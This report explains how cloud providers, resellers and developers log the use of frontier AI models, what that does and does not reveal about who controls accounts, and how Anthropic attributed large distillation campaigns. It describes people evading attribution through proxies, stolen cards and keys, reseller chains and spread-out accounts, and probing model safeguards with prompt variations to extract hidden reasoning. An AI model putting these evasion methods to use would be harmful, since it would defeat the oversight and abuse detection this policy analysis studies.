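# Identifying Who Uses and Fine-Tunes Frontier AI Models from Cloud Records

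## How outsiders reach a frontier model, and who can see them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most people and organisations that use these models never hold a copy. They send requests over a network to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. The firm that runs the server records this traffic, at least for billing and security. Governments would like to know whether those records could identify the users. That depends largely on how users reach the model, because each route leaves different records with different firms.

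Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that help determine the model's outputs (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, 2025). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. API (application programming interface) access means using a model by sending requests to a server that holds the weights. An API key is a secret string sent with each request. It links the request to an account but not to the person who sent it, because anyone with a copy of the key can use it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change its behaviour or skills.

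Two kinds of record matter throughout this report. An activity record is a log entry that shows which account did what, when and from where, but not the text exchanged. A content record is the stored text of prompts, outputs or training files.

### Five routes

The simplest route is the developer's own API. The customer opens an account with the developer, receives a key and pays the bill, so one firm holds the customer's name, the activity records and any content it keeps. The reliability of the name varies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) and found that all four authenticate accounts and can trace requests back to them. This is still "not full regulatory KYC" (know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity and often its ownership). Anthropic asks for identity documents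 only in defined circumstances. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would require a government ID and a live selfie from some new accounts.

Outsiders can also reach a frontier model through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, storage or hosted models over a network. AWS sells Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in two forms that look alike on the invoice. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into an account owned by the Bedrock team. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or outputs inside it. On the other product, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the customer signs in and pays through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and outputs.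 AWS handles billing and identity metadata. Anthropic also learns the customer's name, because sign-up creates a new Anthropic organisation and the form asks for its name, type, country and intended use. An investigator who knows only that a company "used Claude through AWS" must find out which product it used to know which firm to ask for the prompts and outputs.

These arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, AWS's Bedrock documentation described a setting, required for certain models, that let AWS share customers' prompts and outputs with the developer. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS no longer shared content with developers. For three models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), it now keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS staff rather than the developer's may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access.

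A reseller buys access to models or computing power and sells it to its customers. Many resellers are ordinary intermediaries. Stanford University, for example, runs a gateway to several vendors' models, negotiates a discount with the vendors and charges its users by usage. The reseller has the end customer's name, the supplier has the reseller's name, and prompts and responses pass through both. Unofficial resellers also operate in a grey market, and Tom's Hardware reports that they collect every prompt and response that crosses their servers.

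A managed fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model without holding a copy of it. The customer uploads training files, the provider trains an adjusted version on its own machines, and the customer then uses that version over an API. An undated Anthropic brochure advertised fine-tuning of Claude through Bedrock and described AWS as the only cloud provider offering it at the time. The operator holds the training files as well as the usual account details. Ansari treats the fine-tuner as a separate role from the developer, the deployer and the end user because fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. Managed fine-tuning keeps the model on the provider's platform, so those controls can still apply.

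Finally, a customer can obtain the weights and run them on rented or owned chips. The leading US developers keep their weights private, so this route mostly involves openly published models, which are slightly behind the frontier. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* puts the gap at months and reports that US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model about six months older.

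*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and interviews with providers to describe what companies that rent out chips can see about their customers. A provider has names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses. It also has the type of hardware and the hours of use, and usually the power draw and the traffic between machines. By design, it normally cannot inspect the customer's code, data or weights. According to the paper, customers can falsify much of the identifying information, but the hours of chip time are very hard to alter. This makes identifying users difficult, because the records that are hardest to fake don't show who the customer is. No outside firm has any record of use on chips that the customer owns.

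| Route | Who holds the customer's identity | Who holds activity records | Who can see content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud provider's hosted version, run by the provider (Bedrock) | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, for models that require retention |
| Cloud storefront, run by the developer (Claude Platform on AWS) | Both | Both, in part | Developer |
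| Reseller | Reseller; the supplier has only the reseller's name | Both, each for its own customer | Reseller and whoever runs the model |
| Managed fine-tuning | Operator of the service | Operator | Operator, including training files |
| Weights on rented chips | Compute provider | Compute provider (hours, power, network) | Normally only the customer |
| Weights on owned chips | No outside firm | No outside firm | Only the owner |

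### Account, controller, purpose

A worrying request raises three questions: which account sent it, who controls that account, and what the model was being used for. No single check can answer all three.

Provider logs are good at identifying the account behind a request. Ansari rates account identification and request tracing as deployable now, with products in use at all four vendors. The paper also rates the mechanism against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and skill, and finds it adequate in two, partial in two, inadequate in two and irrelevant in six. These are largely one author's judgements (a second rater checked seven of the paper's twenty mechanisms), but the pattern is plausible, because tracing a request to an account works well only until someone takes steps to hide who controls the account.

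Attribution is the inference from an account's records to the person, organisation or state behind it. Most of the work is finding evidence outside the log of who controls the account. A key doesn't reliably identify a person, because employees share keys, thieves copy them, and software holds them. AWS supplies tools for generating short-lived keys that a customer can give to a separate program. Someone else may also own or control the company that holds the account. For this reason Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the beneficial owner, the party that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

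A customer's purpose is even harder to establish. A compute provider can often tell from technical data alone what kind of computation a customer is running, but not what it is for. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at telling apart AI workloads across ten model designs, but warn that the test conditions were tidier than real data centres and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Content records provide better evidence of purpose, though a question about a software flaw reads much the same whether it comes from the engineer who must patch it or an attacker who wants to exploit it. The "intended use" box on a sign-up form records only what the customer claims.

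Proposals for oversight sometimes treat verifying a client's identity and verifying their intent as one task. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines know-your-customer practice as verifying a client's "identity and intent", and lists identity checks alongside documentation of planned AI projects. Both may be worth having, but a government that adopts the combined label could wrongly believe that identity checks, such as passport scans, also verify intent.

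### One request through a reseller

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer at a manufacturing company asks the company's internal assistant to explain a technical document. The IT department built the assistant and gave it a single API key, bought from a reseller, for all staff. The reseller checks the company's key, replaces it with its own and forwards the text to the model developer's API. The answer returns the same way.

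If the manufacturer's assistant logs requests by user, the manufacturer knows which employee asked and probably why. The reseller handled the prompt and answer, and knows that the manufacturer's key made a request at a certain minute from the manufacturer's server, but it doesn't have the employee's name. The developer also handled the text and knows that the reseller's account made the request, but it doesn't know about the manufacturer. If the reseller buys from Bedrock instead, AWS has the information the developer would have had, and the developer knows nothing about the request.

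An investigator has to trace this chain in reverse. The developer flags a prompt and can name the reseller. The reseller has to match the developer's entry to one of its own, by time and size or by a shared request number, and can then name the company. The company has to match its own records in the same way to identify the engineer. Each step needs a separate demand for records, possibly in a different country, and depends on a log that the firm may have deleted or never kept. If the prompt contains the company's name, the investigator can skip most of these steps, which is one reason content records attract much more interest and resistance than activity records. An intermediary can easily break the chain on purpose. Okta notes that a proxy that does not pass on the original network address hides its customers' identity.

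Customers can also be wrong about which model they are using. *KBF* (2026) presents a method for testing whether a reseller's API serves the advertised model, by checking recall of facts near the limit of the genuine model's knowledge. In an audit of 28 resold or relayed endpoints, seven gave answers statistically inconsistent with the advertised model, and the mismatches clustered on premium Claude models. A company's invoice for Claude is therefore weak evidence that Claude answered its requests. If an investigator finds no matching entry in the developer's logs, the reseller may have substituted another model, and the logs may be complete.

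### Why governments ask, and why others object

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is one of the agencies with the most use for knowing who uses a frontier model. It enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial items, "dual-use" technologies and certain military-related products, according to National Law Review. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad or to a foreign person; University of South Florida's *Export Controls* describes it as approval for the specific activity named in the application. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, under the deemed-export rule. The destination is that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency,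 according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). Identifying a user can therefore mean establishing their citizenship or permanent residency, which a card number or network address can't do.

BIS had advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computational capacity to others. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an interim rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that guidance. Under the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in China or certain other countries.

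Governments want to identify users for three main reasons. The most familiar is misuse. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warns that future models could help non-experts obtain biological weapons or carry out automated cyberattacks, and after such an incident someone has to find out who was responsible. The second reason, which the paper emphasises most, is export control. At the time, US rules stopped Chinese firms from buying certain chips, but they could still use those chips through a cloud account, with no formal oversight. More recently, export controls have also covered models. Mondaq reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily required licences before Anthropic could offer its two newest models to any foreign person. The third reason is copying. A customer who gathers enough of a model's outputs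 can train a rival on them, a technique called distillation, and Willison (2026) notes that some buyers of resold access are collecting data for this purpose.

The objections concern privacy, cost and competition. When Bedrock began requiring some customers to share data with Anthropic, the security researcher Chris Farris argued, in a critique quoted by InfoQ (2026), that AWS had given up the neutral position between companies and model developers that made the service worth buying. Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by arguing that frontier-scale computing has few customers, nearly all of them companies, while data-protection law mainly shields individuals. That seems largely right for rented chips, but it does not apply to hosted models, which they leave outside their scope and whose customers include ordinary people. Ansari observes that monitoring each query affects privacy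 in a way that monitoring each training run does not. The cost of checking also differs, because checking a handful of firms that rent thousands of chips is much less work than checking everyone who sends small automated requests. On competition, Egan and Heim themselves opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access, arguing that American providers would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. Customers who dislike the checks can also download an open model, and if they run it on their own chips, no provider has a log to search.

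## What cloud model services record

Cloud providers designed their logging tools mainly so that customers could monitor their own staff and software. The default settings don't help a government identify a customer, and on all three of the largest clouds, the customer decides whether its own account holds a full record of its model calls.

### Logs in the customer's account

Amazon Bedrock writes model calls to CloudTrail, AWS's general record of actions in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, CloudTrail is active as soon as a customer opens an account, and it records the most common kinds of model call without any set-up. The sample entry gives the account number, user name, access key ID, time, network address, client software and model, but not the prompt or answer. When the model streams its answer piece by piece, Bedrock adds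 a second entry at the end with the number of tokens (the word fragments models process) in the request and the answer. AWS warns that counting both entries overstates usage, an easy mistake for an investigator working from an exported file.

CloudTrail's built-in viewer shows the last 90 days of entries. To keep an ongoing record, a customer has to create a "trail", which copies entries into storage the customer specifies.

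Bedrock has another endpoint (the network address to which software sends its requests), called bedrock-mantle, with different defaults. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail records model calls on this endpoint only if the customer turns recording on and pays for it. CloudTrail does record the creation of fine-tuning jobs by default. Two customers using the same model on Bedrock can therefore have very different logs because their software calls different endpoints.

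Storing prompts and outputs requires a separate feature. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes it as disabled by default and unavailable for calls through bedrock-mantle. Once a customer enables it, Bedrock saves the full text of requests and answers in the customer's account, along with the identity that made each call. The customer can later delete the logging configuration. The feature works well for a company investigating an employee, but it is much less useful to a government investigating the company, because the company decides whether to keep logs.

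AWS also keeps some content itself to detect abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this includes traffic from Anthropic's Fable models and from OpenAI's models, apart from a few openly published ones. For the OpenAI models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier (an automated system that labels text) has flagged, and keeps it for up to 30 days. AWS retains nothing for many other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. If a customer lets Bedrock route requests between regions, AWS stores any retained text in the region that processed the request, which may be in a different country from the one where the customer sent it.

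Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service leaves more to the customer, who controls whether records of individual requests exist and how long they last. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* describes separate stores for metrics, logs and the "activity log". Azure collects the metrics and the activity log automatically. Individual requests appear in the resource logs, which Azure stores only after the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" and picks a destination, as Packt's *Unlocking Creativity with Azure OpenAI* explains.

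Even then, Azure's default logging omits the text of inputs and outputs, according to *Azure OpenAI Integration*, documentation from Elastic, a company that sells log-analysis software. A customer that wants them can route its requests through a Microsoft gateway product that records prompts. The sample entry in Elastic's *Azure OpenAI* includes a category, an ID for matching related events and the caller's network address, with the last part masked. If real entries are masked the same way, an investigator can narrow the caller's address only to a block of 256.

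Google's Vertex AI, which Anthropic's documentation calls Agent Platform, works similarly. Google Cloud always records administrative actions, such as changes to permissions. It classes model calls as "data access", which for most services is logged only if the customer turns that log on. Entries give the caller's network address and the email address of the account used. The email address can identify an employee, but programs usually call models through a "service account", whose address identifies only the program. Google keeps data-access entries for 30 days unless the customer sets a longer period. A separate feature, also off by default, copies requests and responses into a database table the customer owns.

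As with AWS, an investigator has to find out which firm runs the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Anthropic processes the data for the version it manages and for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

### What the developers keep

Developers keep their own records to detect abuse, and customers can't turn these off without the developer's agreement. OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier results in "abuse monitoring logs". Anthropic's documents are not quite consistent. *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes automatic deletion within 30 days. An investigator should probably assume that the text of an ordinary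 request will be gone within a month, if it was stored at all.

For compliance, both companies also give each enterprise customer a feed of its own staff's activity. OpenAI tells customers to download this data continuously if they want to keep it longer.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs sent through the API | Up to 30 days by default | Deleted within 30 days, or not retained |
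| The same, for the strongest models | Up to 30 days by default; zero retention possible | At least 30 days; zero retention only by exception |
| Content that classifiers flag | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Enterprise compliance feed | 30 days | 6 years for the activity feed |

Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer discards prompts and responses once it has answered. OpenAI requires prior approval for this, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. Even under these agreements, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and both companies keep what the law requires.

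These contracts cover only content. OpenAI separately defines "system data", which includes account information, profiles of end users, usage statistics and billing information. The developer still has a zero-retention customer's name, payment record and history of use. It can identify the account but loses most of its evidence about the customer's purpose.

Anthropic applies its stricter rule to what it calls Covered Models. *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with the 5.2 models added on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss this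 pattern.

Many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept, and both developers have since offered alternatives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks across related requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with a key the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and receive alerts directly. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable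 models with zero retention, though on Bedrock this option ends on 31 December 2026.

These designs move the most informative evidence from the developer to the customer. This may not matter much when a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank has good reason to hand over its logs. It matters more if the customer is a front company or a careless reseller. Anthropic says that certain products built on Claude may extend zero retention to their eligible business customers, so a lot depends on how carefully the companies offering those products check who their customers are.

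OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer. Under one arrangement, it stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, used to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read flagged content. In both cases OpenAI gives the customer advance written notice, which is fair to honest customers but also alerts dishonest ones before the change takes effect.

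### One model call, field by field

The invented entry below records the engineer's question from the earlier reseller example, assuming the reseller bought its access from Bedrock. It combines fields from several of AWS's samples and adds a safety label like the classifier results that OpenAI stores. The third column shows whether each field helps identify the account, its controller or the purpose.

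| Field | Invented value | Question | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-12 09:14:07.312 UTC | None alone | Where to look in the reseller's log |
| Account number | 482200917364 | Account | The request came from the reseller's account |
| User name | gateway-prod | Account | The reseller's label for its own software |
| Access key ID | KEY-EXAMPLE-07 | Account | Which key was in use, but not who had it |
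| Network address | 198.51.100.24 | Controller | The location of the reseller's server, not the engineer's |
| Client software | Python library on Linux | Controller | Very little; many customers use it, and a sender can fake it |
| Caller's tag | client: 0381 | Controller | The reseller's code for the manufacturer |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Purpose | Very little; the model has many uses |
| Tokens in and out | 6,214 and 388 | Purpose | Probably a long document and a short answer |
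| Safety label | No flag | Purpose | An automated guess that the request was harmless |
| Request ID | a71f-0c2e | None alone | A link to other records of the same call |
| Prompt and output | Not stored | Purpose | Nothing |

The controller fields mostly identify the reseller, except for the tag, which anyone with the reseller's customer list could use to find the manufacturer in one step. The tag is the only field in Bedrock's prompt-and-output log that the caller supplies, and it is optional, so the reseller could leave it blank or enter a meaningless value.

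Anthropic's API has a more formal version called user profiles, which lets a business send Anthropic metadata about its own end customers. Anthropic keeps this metadata until the business deletes the profile. A rule requiring resellers to attach a stable code for each end customer would let a developer group one customer's requests without learning the customer's name. An investigator would still have to ask the reseller for the name, but would know which record to request.

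### Designing a log for investigations

A log meant for investigations would need most of the fields above, with a few changes. It should record the full network address and port number, because internet providers often put many subscribers behind one address and need the port to tell them apart. Each intermediary should pass on the request ID it received. The log should also record the exact model version, since a company can change the model it runs under the same name.

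Operators would do best to keep identity, activity and content records in separate stores, each with its own encryption keys and staff. The identity store would hold names, documents and payment details, while the other two would identify each customer only by a random code. An analyst could then study suspicious activity without knowing whose it was, and would need separate approval to look up the name. This would slow the response to an attack in progress, so the operator would need an emergency procedure and a review of each use.

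Two firms' log entries are hard to match by time unless their clocks agree closely. Suppose a reseller sends a developer 50 requests a second, and their clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction. An entry in the developer's log could then match any of about 200 entries in the reseller's. If the clocks agree to within ten milliseconds, there is usually only one candidate. Firms can achieve this by synchronising their servers with a common time source and recording times in UTC. If they haven't, token counts can help rule out some candidates.

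The right retention period depends on how long misuse takes to discover. Thirty days is enough to spot a burst of suspicious requests, but too short for an incident that a victim discovers months later. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also create a large store of private text that thieves could steal and courts could demand. A reasonable compromise is to keep identity and activity records much longer than content. Anthropic already does something similar with flagged material, whose classifier scores it can keep for five years longer than the text. Activity records are still sensitive, because the times and volume of someone's requests can reveal a lot about their work.

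The operator also has to control who searches the log and keep a record of every search. Anthropic says only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained conversations from its Covered Models, and that each access goes into a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers can't suppress. It gives no details of how this works. OpenAI logs all authenticated requests to its compliance interface. A useful search record would include the person searching, the legal authority, the search terms and the number of results. The number of results is needed to distinguish a search for one named suspect from one that returned ten thousand customers.

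### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Whoever runs a log can usually edit it, so a court may want evidence that nobody has altered the entries. One common way to provide this evidence uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that gives that code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on that entry and on the previous entry's code.

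In a simplified example, a log has three entries, for requests of 412, 95 and 880 tokens. The starting code is 0. Each new code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the new entry's token count and dividing by 997.

1. The first code is 412, because 0 × 31 + 412 = 412, which is already less than 997.
2. The second is 903, because 412 × 31 + 95 = 12,867, which leaves a remainder of 903.
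3. The third is 957, because 903 × 31 + 880 = 28,873, which leaves a remainder of 957.

The operator gives the final code, 957, to an outside party such as a regulator. Later, someone changes the second entry from 95 to 59. When an auditor recalculates the chain, the second code comes out as 867 and the third as 838. The regulator has 957, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the log. If the operator also gave the regulator the earlier codes, the auditor can locate the change by finding the first code that differs.

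A forger could easily cheat this toy rule by adjusting the third entry to bring the final code back to 957. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. CloudTrail offers customers the same kind of check. Each of its digest files contains hashes of recent log files and refers to the previous digest.

The outside deposit is essential because an operator that keeps all the codes itself can alter an entry, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. Even with deposits, the operator can rewrite anything added since the last one, so more frequent deposits give better protection.

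A hash chain also can't prove that every event was logged. If the operator never writes an entry for a request, the chain is still valid. Nor can it prove that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. If the operator enters a false customer name, the chain only reveals later changes to that name. Auditors have to look for gaps by comparing the log with records that someone else holds, such as a customer's log or invoices. If a customer paid for ten million tokens and the log shows only eight million, entries are probably missing. This comparison fails if the operator and the customer both want to hide the traffic.

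### Matching records without pooling them

Someone who spreads misuse over several providers may not stand out to any of them. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic describe can link accounts within one company. To find links between companies, providers could use private set intersection, which lets two parties learn which items appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. They could also send all their customer records to a central database, but it would be an obvious target for thieves and a tempting resource for governments.

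Exchanging hashes of the items isn't enough. There are only about 4.3 billion network addresses of the older, shorter type, so a computer can hash all of them and look up the answers. One well-known method adds a secret on each side. Suppose providers A and B want to compare the payment cards behind suspicious accounts:

1. Both convert each card number into another number by the same public rule.
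2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a* and sends the results to B.
3. B raises these to its own secret power *b* and returns them in the same order.
4. B also raises its own numbers to the power *b*, shuffles them and sends them to A, which raises them to the power *a*.
5. A compares the two lists. A card *x* on both lists gives the same result on each, because (*x*^*a*)^*b* = (*x*^*b*)^*a*.

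In this arithmetic, both firms keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the original cards. A learns which of its cards B also has and roughly how long B's list is. B learns only the length of A's list, unless A tells it the result.

If each firm has a million cards, the procedure requires them to calculate four million powers in total, which probably takes minutes on an ordinary server. Each pair of providers has to run it separately, so four providers need six runs.

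Other drawbacks are likely to matter more. The method finds only exact matches, so providers must format their records the same way, and a customer who uses a different card at each provider will not be matched. Network addresses produce false matches because unrelated people share them. A dishonest participant can add guesses to its list to find out whether a particular person is a rival's customer. A match still discloses something about that customer, so the providers need a legal basis for the exchange. The method seems best suited to short lists of accounts that each provider already has reason to suspect.

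### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Once the high-risk rules apply, companies that supply these systems and organisations that use them will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, whereas developers usually keep prompts for 30 days.

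The duty has a different purpose, however. Its logs are meant to help people notice when a system may be causing a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor how it performs. "High-risk" covers certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, and the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't require developers to log who sends requests.

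The Act's most detailed logging requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. In this case the Act requires logs to identify people on the user's side, but only the staff who check the matches.

A company that builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of Claude would therefore have to log how the tool operates, but Article 12 would not require Anthropic to find out which recruiter was using the tool.

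## How Anthropic traced copying campaigns to companies

In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly copying Claude's abilities through large networks of false accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these companies had good reason to hide their identities. Anthropic says it identified them mainly from its own records, with some help from other firms. The accusations are a useful test of how well such records can identify users, although Anthropic has published little of the evidence.

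### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. It can be used to copy a rival's model, but according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

A company can copy a rival's model (the teacher) without its weights by sending it many prompts, saving the answers, and training its own model (the student) on them. Given a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next in the teacher's answer. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower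 the average penalty, and after enough examples the student tends to answer as the teacher would.

Copiers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result. Some developers now hide this reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, and suggests that fear of distillation probably led Google to stop showing Gemini's reasoning. The Hacker News reports that Google has since disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract it.

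A strong model can also grade a weaker model's work. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better answers.

Anthropic's February post alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, a narrower claim than The Hacker News's statement that unauthorised distillation is illegal. Anthropic later alleged that the networks behind these campaigns also used stolen cards and API keys, which would be a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose.

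### Four disclosures in eight months

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the source of over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

Anthropic made the second accusation in a letter of 10 June to the two leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that Anthropic made the same accusation to White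 House officials.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies, including all four it had already named.

| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report | Accounts, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
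| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Over 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | No figure |
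| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so comparing the totals doesn't give a fair ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate during those two weeks was more than three times Moonshot's average.

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the September report about 1.6 million. The published figures don't show whether the campaign sped up after the letter or Anthropic later connected more accounts to Alibaba.

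Individual accounts often sent an unremarkable number of requests. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's June figures average about 26 per account per day, which a single programmer could easily exceed. A provider that looks only for unusually busy accounts would miss much of this traffic. At Alibaba's peak, however, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 860 each.

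Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from their own models. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, uploaded surveillance footage of a person the customer was tracking. DeepSeek forwarded a request that exposed passwords for a Russian government database. A government that obtained Anthropic's records to investigate the copying would also obtain sensitive material about people and organisations that had no dealings with Anthropic.

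The fourth disclosure was about defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measure: limits on moving reasoning data between accounts; classifiers that block attempts to extract it; and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers.

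Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figures would look better than they are if a copier used a method it didn't notice. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the results itself, without an independent audit, and that copiers may have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

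Anthropic can use all of these defences without knowing who the copier is. Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. It needs only good evidence that an account is part of a campaign to ban it, but naming Alibaba to the Senate required evidence about who ran the campaign.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence". It cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, "infrastructure indicators" and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. For DeepSeek, it also mentioned shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

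Matching addresses can link supposedly unrelated accounts. If fifty of them use one server, the same person or group probably controls them all. An address can also suggest an organisation if it is in a range registered to that organisation. But a proxy replaces the user's address with its own. According to Anthropic, one of Alibaba's account pools used proxies on home internet connections, so tracing those addresses could lead an investigator to a household that knew nothing about the accounts. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

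A payment card shared by many accounts is stronger evidence of common control, because strangers seldom share cards. Investigators may also be able to ask the bank for the cardholder's name, but this will be the victim's name if the card is stolen, or the reseller's if the accounts were bought through one, and a reseller may have hundreds of customers.

Anthropic based the most specific claims in its February post on request metadata. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, but it doesn't say which fields it used. Some fields come from the sender, as in the log entry in the previous section, and people who are careful about their address and payment can forget that their software also sends a user name. A forger could put a rival's name in the same fields, but would have to do so consistently across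 many accounts. Forgery seems unlikely for campaigns of this size, though outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the fields.

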